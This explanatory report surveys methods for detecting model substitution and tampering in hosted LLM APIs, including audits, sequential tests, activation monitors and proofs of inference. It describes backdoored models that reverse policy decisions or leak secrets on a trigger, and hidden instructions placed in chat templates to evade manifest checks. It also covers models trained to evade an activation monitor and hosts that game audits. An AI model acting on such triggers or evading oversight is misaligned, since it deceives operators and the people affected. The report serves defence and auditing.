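Three requests are too few to judge a single prompt. Even if nothing has changed, all three answers to an evenly tied prompt will be the same a quarter of the time. If the ties are even and the answers independent, this happens with all five prompts at once only about one time in a thousand. B3IT therefore computes the total variation distance for each prompt and averages the results. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies of each answer, so a shift from 50/50 to 100/0 gives 0.5.

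On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 per year of hourly checks, again at GPT-4.1 prices. Model Equality Testing, which the researchers had adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.61 on a similar budget and needed $67 to reach 0.88. From this comparison, the researchers claim that B3IT costs one-thirtieth as much as other text-only methods.

They then searched 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input for 76% of the endpoints, or 78% if they also counted models that always reason before answering. At two endpoints, the host hid the model's reasoning, so they could not see the first token it produced.

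For continuous monitoring, they checked 53 endpoints from an earlier and partly different selection once a day for 23 days. They found eight lasting changes, in which the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. The host Together AI confirmed one of them in its public changelog, where it reported redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. Customers could have learned of this from the changelog, but a program still sending the old name would have kept getting answers.

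Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate found by logprob tracking. The period was short and the endpoints were among the cheapest available, so the difference may not mean much. Still, an operator using a low-cost host should probably expect at least one change within a year.

Because B3IT and logprob tracking examine only the first token, they can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. They also test only the provider's endpoint. A one-letter prompt sent straight to the API bypasses the hospital's own prompt, guidelines and filters, so the hospital has to check those separately, with a manifest or with questions sent through the hospital's assistant.

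### A host that tries to pass the test

A host that secretly uses a cheaper model has a reason to deceive an auditor, unlike one that has only changed its servers. Cai and colleagues studied which audits still detect the substitution when the host tries to hide it. In their scenarios, a host might compress the model, send only a random share of requests to the substitute, or recognise benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model.

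No audit that relied on text alone withstood every evasion strategy. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing could not detect that the model had been compressed. Benchmark tests are easy to evade because their questions are public. Tests based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) resisted some strategies but not others. Log probabilities offered stronger guarantees where the API returned them.

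One defence is to make the audit look like ordinary use. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the endpoint only once and choose prompts that resemble those of real users. A host that watches for repeated or odd prompts, such as the letter "x" every hour, then sees nothing unusual.

The auditor also generates many answers to each prompt with its own copy of the model. It scores every answer by how far down the model's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens fall, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the local ones. If the two models are the same, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the ranks from hundreds of prompts cluster near one end, the models differ. In simulations with compressed, fine-tuned and entirely different models, Zhu and colleagues found this test more powerful than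 the MMD test for the same number of requests.

### API-TAIL

Honest hosts choose their own sampling temperatures, drop unlikely tokens, add penalties for repetition and insert default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. An audit that compares a host with one reference copy may therefore falsely indicate a substitution. If the auditor raises the alarm threshold to allow for these differences, the audit may no longer detect real substitutions.

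In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of the rank test and the MMD test so that neither would flag a range of legitimate settings. Both tests then had zero power against a host that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests and were promoting a rival method, so the comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to the tests. But power was also zero in a separate trial with more answers per prompt, which was closer to how Gao and colleagues had used the MMD test.

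Their own method, API-TAIL, starts from the idea that a host's settings shift all of its answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that stand out. The auditor runs the endpoint's answers through its own copy of the model and asks how surprising each one is. The surprisal of a token is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the copy assigns to it. The score of an answer is

*z* = Σₜ (*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σₜ *σ*ₜ²),

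where *s*ₜ is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, and *H*ₜ and *σ*ₜ² are the mean and variance that surprisal would have if the copy had chosen the token itself. Suppose again that the model gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.7, "risky" 0.2 and "safe" 0.1. With natural logarithms, the expected surprisal is 0.80 and its standard deviation is 0.70. "Dangerous" has a surprisal of 0.36, so it scores −0.6, while "safe" has a surprisal of 2.30 and scores 2.1. One such word proves nothing, but an answer with ten equally unlikely choices in ten similar positions would score nearly 7.

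All these quantities depend on the temperature, which the auditor does not know. API-TAIL tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores of the whole batch sum closest to zero. This corrects for most of the effect of an honest host's settings. API-TAIL then counts the unusual answers, those that still score above 3. To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that only 5% of audits exceed under each configuration, and uses the largest of these counts. In one test, the threshold was 7 unusual answers out of 200.

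Mei and colleagues tested this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, with both short and long answers. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. They then mixed in answers from cheaper or older models, in 16 combinations of model, answer length and substitute. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution rate, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

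The three weak results all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the Qwen model. On short answers, power was 0.33 when the substitute's answers came from one host and 0.42 when they came from the developer's platform. On long answers, it was 0.69 for the host and zero for the developer's platform. Power for long answers from the developer's platform stayed at or below 0.07 even when a quarter of all answers came from the older model and the auditor sent 400 requests. Mei and colleagues do not explain why the same model was so much harder to detect from one source than the other. This is worrying for operators because a host might well have left an older release of the same model running.

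API-TAIL's definition of honesty may also differ from the operator's. Its legitimate configurations include versions compressed to 8 and 4 bits per weight, so the method is designed to accept changes that a hospital may not have approved. Endpoints that compressed the Qwen model to 4 bits almost always passed. But an endpoint that served the right model and openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A hospital that wants to detect compression would do better with a test for changes.

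*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which needs the provider's cooperation. It uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. Before launch, a trusted auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes its summaries use a secret set of words more often, and later counts those words. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection to 79%. A more basic limitation is that the method tests only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the approved model and the answer with a cheaper one.

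### What happens when an operator tests every week

Repeating a test makes detections more likely, as well as false alarms. Suppose the bank uses API-TAIL every week to audit a host of Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 short answers each time. The highest false-alarm rate for an honest host in that setting was 3.5%. If the audits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.035)⁵² ≈ 0.84.

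Now suppose the host starts to answer a tenth of requests with the previous release, against which one audit has a power of 0.33. The chance that at least one of the next four audits detects this is

1 − (1 − 0.33)⁴ ≈ 0.80.

Four weak audits are fairly good at finding a substitution within a month, but the bank will probably also accuse an honest host at some point during the year. The 3.5% false-alarm rate was the worst case. Most honest Qwen hosts had rates of 0.2% or less, which would give at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in a year, but the bank does not know in advance which rate applies to its host.

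An operator could wait for two alarms within four audits. In any group of four, the chance of a false accusation falls from 13% to 0.7%, but the chance of catching the substitution halves to 40%. This rule also discards information, because it treats an audit that narrowly missed the threshold the same as one that found nothing unusual.

Sequential tests use all the results and let the operator check them as often as it likes. Stability Monitor bases its version on e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the endpoint has changed, at odds that are fair if it has not. A gambler who starts with one dollar and bets all her money each week ends up with the product of the payouts. If the odds are fair, the chance that she ever reaches 20 dollars is at most one in 20. An operator that raises an alarm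 when the product of its e-values reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it keeps testing.

A simple way to turn a p-value *p* into an e-value is to compute 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.01 gives 5, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.7, so an unremarkable week reduces the running product. Seven weeks in a row with a p-value of 0.1 give a product of about 25, which raises an alarm even though no single week would have. A test can eventually detect a small shift this way, such as the temperature change that Stability Monitor needed 18 fingerprints to detect. However, it reacts more slowly, since a single p-value of 0.01 would trigger an ordinary 5% test at once but is not enough here.

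This arithmetic assumes that repeated comparisons are more independent than they are in real audits. Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline. If the baseline happens to contain a few odd answers, each later fingerprint will look different from it, and one unlucky draw will be counted repeatedly as evidence of a change. The bet is then no longer fair from week to week, and the 5% guarantee may not hold. Leshin and colleagues cite general methods for combining e-values but do not explain how they deal with the shared baseline. A larger baseline sample would reduce the problem.

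The results of weekly audits of an honest host are also correlated, because its settings usually stay the same. If those settings happen to make its answers look like a substitution, the host will fail repeatedly, as the endpoint with its own system prompt did. If the results were completely dependent, the chance of any false alarm during the year would be 3.5% instead of 84%, but a bank that had one would have one every week. Mei and colleagues estimated their false-alarm rates from thousands of audits simulated with stored answers, so the figures do not show how an honest host's results vary over a year.

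If the bank runs its audits only on Sunday mornings, it will miss a host that uses the cheaper model only at busy times. If the test's power to detect a change is zero, as it was for one source of the older Qwen model, repeating the audit doesn't help. The bank can improve its chances by varying the time of day and the prompts, but it should keep some prompts fixed so that it can still compare the answers with January's.

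*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using a small test to decide when to run a larger one. A bank could check border inputs every day and, after an alarm, run several hundred of its recorded loan questions through the whole assistant. Because the second test uses separate questions and answers, a chance result that raised the alarm is unlikely to recur in it. A false alarm then takes a few hundred requests and some staff time, so the bank can keep the daily test sensitive.

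## What tests of the answers cannot show

Suppose the bank audits its loan assistant every week for a year and never finds a change. Someone may still have altered the system so that it misbehaves only when a loan file contains a certain company's name. The name is a trigger, an input feature that switches on hidden behaviour. Unlike fine-tuning or compression, a change that depends on a trigger may leave every test answer the same.

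### A limit on every test of outputs

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, worked out how little such tests can achieve. Let *A* be the approved system and *B* the altered one. For a test input *x*, the total variation distance TV(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*)) is 0 if every answer is equally likely from both systems, and 1 if no answer could come from both. Its average over the test inputs is the output shift:

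ε = E[TV(*A*(*x*), *B*(*x*))].

A test's advantage is its power minus its false-alarm rate, so a test that raises alarms at random has an advantage of zero. For any test that uses *N* independent samples,

advantage ≤ *N*ε.

If we put the same *N* questions to both systems and match their random draws as closely as possible, the two answers to each question differ with probability ε on average. The chance that at least one answer differs is therefore at most *N*ε. If none differs, anyone who reads the answers has to reach the same verdict on both systems. When ε is zero, the answers never differ, so asking more questions doesn't help tell the systems apart.

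Suppose one probe in 10,000 would reveal the change and the operator sends 800 probes. The detection rate can then exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 800 × 0.0001 = 0.08, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 13% chance of detecting the change. Stability Monitor also sends 800 requests, but it repeats a fixed set of prompts, so it will never reveal the change if none of those prompts contains the trigger.

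The operator would need to ask far more questions to be fairly sure of finding the change. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a 95% chance of hitting a trigger takes about ln(20)/ε independent questions, where ε is the probability that a question contains the trigger. That is 2,996 questions if one in 1,000 contains it, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 does. Even then, the operator has to recognise the bad answer.

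Su and colleagues also prove that some test will succeed whenever ε is above zero, but an operator may be unable to use it. Their formula for a sufficient number of samples is (2/ε²) ln(2/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of error. For an ε of 0.0001 and a δ of 5%, this comes to more than 700 million. The test in their proof also requires counting an outcome that the change makes more or less likely, and an operator who doesn't know what changed doesn't know which outcome to count.

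Srivastava proves that choosing each question in light of the earlier answers doesn't help in the worst case, in which the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. A miss then gives no clue to where the triggers are, so *m* questions find one with probability at most *m*ε, however the tester picks them.

The bound depends on the test inputs, which may differ from the inputs the system receives in use. If a company's name appears in none of the bank's test files, ε can be zero even though the company applies for a loan every month. Drawing test cases at random from real work therefore helps. If staff check 3,000 such cases and find nothing wrong, the bank can be about 95% confident that the hidden behaviour affects fewer than one case in 1,000. If the bank handles 20,000 applications a year, that could still mean almost 20 bad assessments annually.

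### DIB-Bench and the choice of judge

A better judge, such as a more capable language model, could grade the answers. Su and colleagues tested this with a benchmark they call DIB-Bench. They built assistants from small open-weight models and gave them 120 invented tasks, such as answering from supplied facts, applying a policy, choosing a tool and keeping a secret. They ran the tasks on an unaltered system and on six tampered ones, each with a single change to the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieved documents, the software dependencies or the output processing. Nine runs gave 7,560 scored examples.

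| Judge | Accepted from the unaltered system | Accepted from tampered systems | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 |

Su and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that stronger judges are worse at noticing tampering. They base it on the rise from 88.6% to 94.1%, but both language models also accept more answers from the unaltered system than the rules do. A lenient judge accepts more answers from both systems, so the difference between the two acceptance rates is a better measure of how well a judge tells the systems apart. That difference is 9.0 points for the standard rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano, so it does not fall steadily as judges get stronger. Two language models are also too few to establish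 a trend, and GPT-5-nano ran with minimal reasoning.

The results show that a judge that grades answers well can still fail to detect changes to the system. If a substituted model gives the right answer, the judge is correct to accept it. In one substitution, the replacement model scored 100% and the original 92.8%. Su and colleagues also asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs that an answer came from a system deviating from its declared policy. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the unaltered system and 52.6% of those from the system with an altered prompt, so its flags did not distinguish the two.

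The averages combine obvious changes with undetectable ones. With the standard rules, about two-thirds of the 9-point difference comes from the change to output processing, which cut acceptance to 61.9%. The change to software dependencies left acceptance at 97.4%, almost the same as for the unaltered system. Acceptance usually fell only on the tasks that tested what had changed. For example, altering the tools cut acceptance to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool but hardly affected the other tasks. Similarly, a hospital whose test includes no patients with kidney disease is unlikely to notice a change that affects only those patients.

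DIB-Bench probably understates what a careful operator can detect. Most of its judges graded answers one at a time, without the approved system's earlier answers for comparison, and Su and colleagues did not run the statistical tests that compare large samples of answers with a baseline. The benchmark did include one method for recognising a model by its style. With 40 probes, this method picked the right model out of three 76.7% of the time, but it doesn't examine the prompt, documents or other components.

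The manifest check rejected every tampered system in the main experiment, which was inevitable because the manifest listed every component that was changed. Two further experiments are more informative. When Su and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, a third of the answers changed, but the check passed because the manifest did not list the temperature. The check failed when they harmlessly rephrased the system prompt, although no decisions changed.

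The tasks were synthetic and the tested models had at most 20 billion parameters, so these percentages are not estimates for a hospital or a bank.

### A hidden instruction in the prompt

Su and colleagues also added an instruction to the system prompt that applied only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's request. On the ordinary tasks, an assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B made exactly the same decisions as before. On 58 tasks that contained the trigger, 81% of its answers were harmful, meaning that it reversed a policy decision or revealed a secret. The figure was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. (The scoring also counted 13.3% of the unaltered Qwen2.5-7B system's answers to ordinary tasks as harmful, so not all of the 81% is necessarily due to the hidden instruction.)

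A hash of the prompt exposed the change. When the researchers instead put the instruction in the chat template, a file that formats the conversation for the model, the check passed because the manifest did not cover that file. Hashing the complete text that reaches the model would detect this change too.

According to Su and colleagues, ε was zero in the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, so no number of tests on ordinary inputs could have revealed the change. Their evidence is too weak for this claim because they compared decisions, while the theorem requires each possible answer to have the same probability before and after the change. An extra instruction will usually shift a model's token probabilities slightly, even when the decision stays the same. An operator who ran tests through the whole assistant and recorded these probabilities might therefore have noticed the change. For the three models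 together, Su and colleagues report only that at least 96.6% of decisions matched, which allows for about four differences in 120 tasks that a comparison with the earlier answers could have found.

The experiment is still a serious warning for operators who only grade answers, because every grader would have accepted a system that did harm about half the time or more when triggered.

### How rare triggers are in practice

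Triggers can also be in a model's weights, if someone has altered its training data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 such models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models', so a bank that looked only at the average would probably have noticed nothing. On one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, some models' scores shifted by as much as 10%. An operator might notice such a shift if it had a baseline from before the tampering.

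Real triggers can be more common than in the theorems' worst case. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases referring to Joe Biden. The model also complied when the requests mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the hidden behaviour. A tester who gets close to the trigger may therefore find it.

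Random testing may produce nothing close to the input that triggers a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour depended on an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. When the researchers had the model write 512 passages without a prompt, only one related to Harry Potter, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the behaviour.

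A systematic search works better if the tester knows what bad behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts, or some 3.6 million requests for one model. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-and-attack combinations. But the researchers had added it to the list themselves, so the experiment tested whether the search could recognise the trigger, not whether an operator would think to try it. The number of candidates also grows quickly with trigger length, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million ordered pairs.

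In the case closest to the bank's, Hughes and colleagues trained some models to write negatively about one famous person, so the trigger was an ordinary mention of him rather than an odd word. The bank can search for this kind of bias by taking one loan file, substituting the name of each of its 2,000 business customers in turn, and looking for names that change the rating. This is much less work than trying every word, but it would miss a trigger that depended on a combination of features, such as a name and a loan size.

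An operator that holds a model's weights can also scan the model for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised, identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The test covered triggers that produce a fixed output, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that recovered the trigger from the weights alone in 14 of 14 ordinary cases on two small models. It recovered the trigger in none of 16 cases where the attacker had planned for the method. Scanning a model before approval can catch a careless attacker's backdoor, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has none, because a careful attacker may have planned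 for the scan.

### Totem and refusal profiles

*Totem* takes a narrower approach and tests whether a model still refuses what it should. Its software runs between the operator's application and the model, and works with any supplier's model. It first sends the approved model a set of probes, records which it refuses, and signs the resulting profile so that nobody can secretly replace it. Later, it sends similar probes to the running model and compares the refusals with the signed profile.

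Totem also "salts" its probes with hidden, unpredictable variations, so a host can't rely on a list of known questions to identify the tests and treat them differently from ordinary work.

The evaluation covered three model families and two kinds of attack. The main result is that Totem detected 70% of swaps to "uncensored" models, with no false positives, while simpler baselines detected none. Uncensored models have been altered to stop refusing, which takes little effort with open weights. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) examines one technique that needs only simple edits to a model's internal activity.

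Totem's abstract calls the 70% a "must-refuse detection rate", which could mean the share of swaps it detected or the share of probes that exposed them. In the first case, Totem misses three swaps in ten, so an operator can't rely on it alone. In the second, five probes would all miss a swap only about 0.2% of the time, if the probes are independent and each has a 70% chance of exposing it. The value of "no false positives" also depends on the number of clean runs, because zero false alarms in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

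A refusal profile also does not measure most of what a hospital or bank cares about. Credit officers rarely ask for anything a model should refuse. If a provider replaced the approved model with a smaller one from the same family, the smaller model might refuse the same requests and still misread a balance sheet. A dosage assistant could double every dose without any change in its refusals. The profile would probably also stay the same if someone edited the prompt to favour one borrower, or removed the line about severe drug interactions.

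Signed baselines and unpredictable probes would work just as well with questions from the operator's own field. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A program can pick a weight at random, such as 62 kg or 71 kg, and check that the assistant answers 930 mg or 1,065 mg. It can generate new questions indefinitely and compute the right answer to each. For the bank, a program could take a loan file, increase the applicant's debts by a random amount, and check that the credit rating does not improve. These probes would catch a general decline in the work the operator relies on, but they would still miss a hidden behaviour whose trigger they did not contain.

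### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Operators can also monitor the model's internal activity as it processes each real question, so they don't have to guess the trigger in advance. This activity may be unusual even when the answer looks normal. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes one such monitor, called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF).

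A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which revises a long list of numbers called the hidden state. With ordinary prompts, the revisions follow a fairly regular pattern. Min and colleagues propose that a trigger disturbs this pattern by diverting the model towards its hidden behaviour.

1. The operator runs 200 clean examples through the model. For each layer ℓ, LCF records the revision *δ*ℓ, which is the hidden state after the layer minus the hidden state before it, at the last token of the prompt.
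2. It computes the mean *μ*ℓ and standard deviation *σ*ℓ of every number in these revisions.
3. When a new question arrives, LCF measures how unusual each layer's revision is, using *s*ℓ = ‖(*δ*ℓ − *μ*ℓ) / *σ*ℓ‖. A small shift in a number that hardly ever varies counts for more than the same shift in one that varies a lot.
4. It puts the layers' scores on a common scale and combines them into one score, allowing for the fact that some layers tend to vary together.
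5. If the combined score is above a threshold, the system withholds the answer and shows a fallback message. The threshold is set so that about 10% of clean examples should exceed it.

All this happens before the model produces its first token, and it slowed the models by less than 0.1%. LCF doesn't require a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. The operator can calibrate it on a model that someone has already tampered with, as long as the 200 examples don't set off the hidden behaviour.

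Min and colleagues tested LCF on four models, with two hidden behaviours and seven kinds of trigger for each, or 56 combinations in all.

| Model | Triggered inputs missed, all 14 combinations | Missed, after exclusions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

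Min and colleagues excluded one combination for Llama-3-8B and one for Qwen2.5-14B, in which LCF missed about 77% of triggered inputs. They did so because the models also misbehaved on clean inputs, which left little difference for LCF to detect. This is reasonable, since ordinary testing has a good chance of catching a model that misbehaves openly. In the worst of the remaining Llama-3-8B combinations, LCF still missed 30% of triggered inputs.

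Other studies find that hidden behaviour leaves internal traces, mostly in simple cases. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, where the hidden behaviour was a harmless switch to French or German. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that monitors of internal states did well on a simple trigger but less well on one that depended on context.

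An attacker who knows about the monitor can train the model to avoid setting it off. Min and colleagues tried this with three kinds of trigger on Llama-3-8B. Without this training, the monitor LCF missed no triggered inputs. With the training at its strongest setting, LCF missed 4% for one kind of trigger, 16.5% for another and 76.5% for the third.

LCF can also help detect instructions that a loan applicant hides in a business plan, a problem that integrity checks don't address. In tests with emails and programming questions, LCF flagged every input that contained a hidden text instruction, on all four models, with false-alarm rates of 13–19%. The calibration examples have to come from the same kind of work as the inputs being checked, since a general set did not transfer to emails or code. The bank would therefore need real loan files that it was confident contained no hidden instructions.

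False alarms are the main practical obstacle. At a 15% false-alarm rate, a hospital that asks 300 questions a day would lose about 45 answers a day. If one question in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 1,500 false alarms for every question with a trigger, and doctors would soon learn to ignore the fallback message. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more triggered inputs through.

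LCF also needs access to the hidden states, which a closed API doesn't provide. An operator that runs the model itself can install LCF, and should add the monitor's code, calibration data and threshold to the manifest. With a hosted model, the provider would have to run LCF, and the operator would have to trust the provider to report the alarms.

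## Proving that the approved model produced a given answer

A host could pass every audit the bank runs and still use a cheaper model for the bank's real loan files, because an audit covers only its own test questions. Other methods let a verifier take a recorded input and output and check whether the approved model produced that output from that input. The least demanding methods require no extra work from the provider, while the strongest can take 50 times as long as producing the answer did.

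### Rerunning the model

A verifier that holds the weights can rerun the model on the recorded text. This is faster than generating the answer because the model generates one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens in one pass. In practice, the verifier can often process three to five times as many tokens per second.

The verifier can't demand identical results, because rounding varies with hardware and server traffic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed an agreed specification of the weights, their precision, the sampling settings and the random seed, and that any differences in the results are ordinary numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider departed from the specification.

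Knowing the seed makes the test much stronger, because a program started from the same seed always produces the same sequence of random numbers. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's raw score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the seed can add the same numbers and work out which token the approved model should have chosen. In the experiments, this token matched the honest provider's for more than 98% of tokens.

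Where the two disagree, the method, called Token-DiFR, measures by how much:

δ = [*z*(*v*) + *T g*(*v*)] − [*z*(*c*) + *T g*(*c*)].

Here *c* is the token the provider returned, *v* is the verifier's choice, *z* is a token's raw score, *g* is its random number and *T* is the temperature. Suppose again that "dangerous", "risky" and "safe" have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, which correspond to raw scores of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. If their random numbers from the seed are 0.1, 1.3 and 0.2, adding these to the raw scores gives −0.26, −0.31 and −2.10, so the verifier chooses "dangerous". Returning "risky" would give the provider a score of only 0.05, which rounding might explain, but returning "safe" would give about 1.8, which is far harder to explain that way. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages over many tokens, and flags the provider if the average exceeds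 a threshold calibrated on honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open-weight models, with about a million tokens for each configuration. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish 4-bit compression from honest runs almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The test also detected a wrong seed, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a simulated bug that ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect the temperature change or the mildest version of the bug when the honest runs came from different kinds of processor. It could detect both when the verifier's hardware matched the provider's.

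The threshold depends on what the verifier accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face's widely used program for running models out of their main honest group because it differed from the reference about as much as the compressed cache did. A hospital would have to make the same kind of choice, and a host that used the excluded software in good faith could fail the check.

The number of tokens also limits what the test can establish about a single answer. A doctor's 50-token warning is too short to reveal most of these changes. The verifier can pool a hundred such warnings, but the result then applies only to the batch as a whole, and a host that used a different model for just one of them would probably escape detection.

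The provider has to disclose its sampling procedure and let customers set the seed, which vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, already supports. If customers can't set the seed, the verifier can test at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, but a host could then behave honestly only at that setting. The verifier can also measure how surprising the answer's tokens are on average. This method needs roughly five to ten times as much data to detect some changes, and a host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. In an experiment, adjusting the temperature made this method barely better than guessing but did not fool Token-DiFR.

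### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

The provider can make a short answer easier to check by also recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computed while producing the answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) shows how to record them compactly.

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the model's last hidden layer and picks out the 128 values with the largest magnitude. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
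2. It encodes the positions and values as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. The polynomial needs 128 coefficients of two bytes each, and the complete record is 258 bytes.
3. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and compares them with the record.
4. It accepts the record if the differences stay below fixed thresholds. For example, at most 38 of the 128 values may differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

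Across different processors and software, unaltered runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while substituting another model produced at least 125. Adding the hidden instruction "Always praise tacos" to the prompt produced at least 67. TOPLOC can therefore detect when a host adds instructions to a law firm's prompt, if the verifier knows the prompt the firm sent. Ong and colleagues reported no errors in these tests, but they warn that small prompt edits and light fine-tuning are much harder to detect.

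A more basic limitation is that TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens. A host can write a memo with a cheap model, run the finished memo through the approved model once, and attach the resulting fingerprint, which will match perfectly. The fingerprint shows that the approved model processed the memo, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues point out the same weakness in their own fingerprinting method, Activation-DiFR, which can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. They recommend combining it with the seed test, which checks the choice of tokens.

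*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) criticises TOPLOC for checking only the last layer. An attacker can disturb early layers or alter the prompt and change the answer while leaving the largest values in the last layer almost the same. In the method the paper proposes, the provider commits to the values at every layer by sending a short string that fixes them without revealing them. The verifier then chooses some layers, and the provider reveals selected values with proof that they match the commitment. The verifier recomputes those values from the weights without needing a graphics processor.

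TensorCommitments detected 96.02% of attacks, compared with 82.59% for TOPLOC. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the provider's time, and verification took 12 milliseconds. The comparison is harsh on TOPLOC because some of the attacks were specifically designed to preserve its fingerprint. One version copied the expected values from an honest run, so the provider would already have done the honest computation. But TOPLOC also did worse against ordinary cost-cutting, detecting 62% of cases of 4-bit compression, compared with 90% for TensorCommitments. The fixed thresholds probably explain much of that gap, since Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from TOPLOC's fingerprints once they calibrated a classifier for each model.

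Checking only some layers can leave changes undetected. When the verifier always checked the layers that most influence the output, a provider that knew this could avoid detection by changing only the others, but only about 4% of its attacks both escaped detection and altered the output. When the verifier chose layers at random, about 20% of attacks escaped detection, and 11% both escaped and altered the output. Baser and colleagues state that their method does not prove the whole computation correct. The method also relies on a one-time setup whose secret numbers must be deleted, because anyone who kept them could forge commitments.

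### Committing before the check

The reliability of the evidence depends partly on when the provider produces it. SVIP, an earlier method, trains a small model to turn a language model's internal values into a fingerprint that the verifier can recognise. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that the provider supplies this fingerprint on request, after it has answered. A dishonest provider can therefore answer customers with a cheaper model and run the approved one only when a verifier asks for evidence. The fingerprint is then genuine, but it comes from a separate computation from the one that produced the customer's answer.

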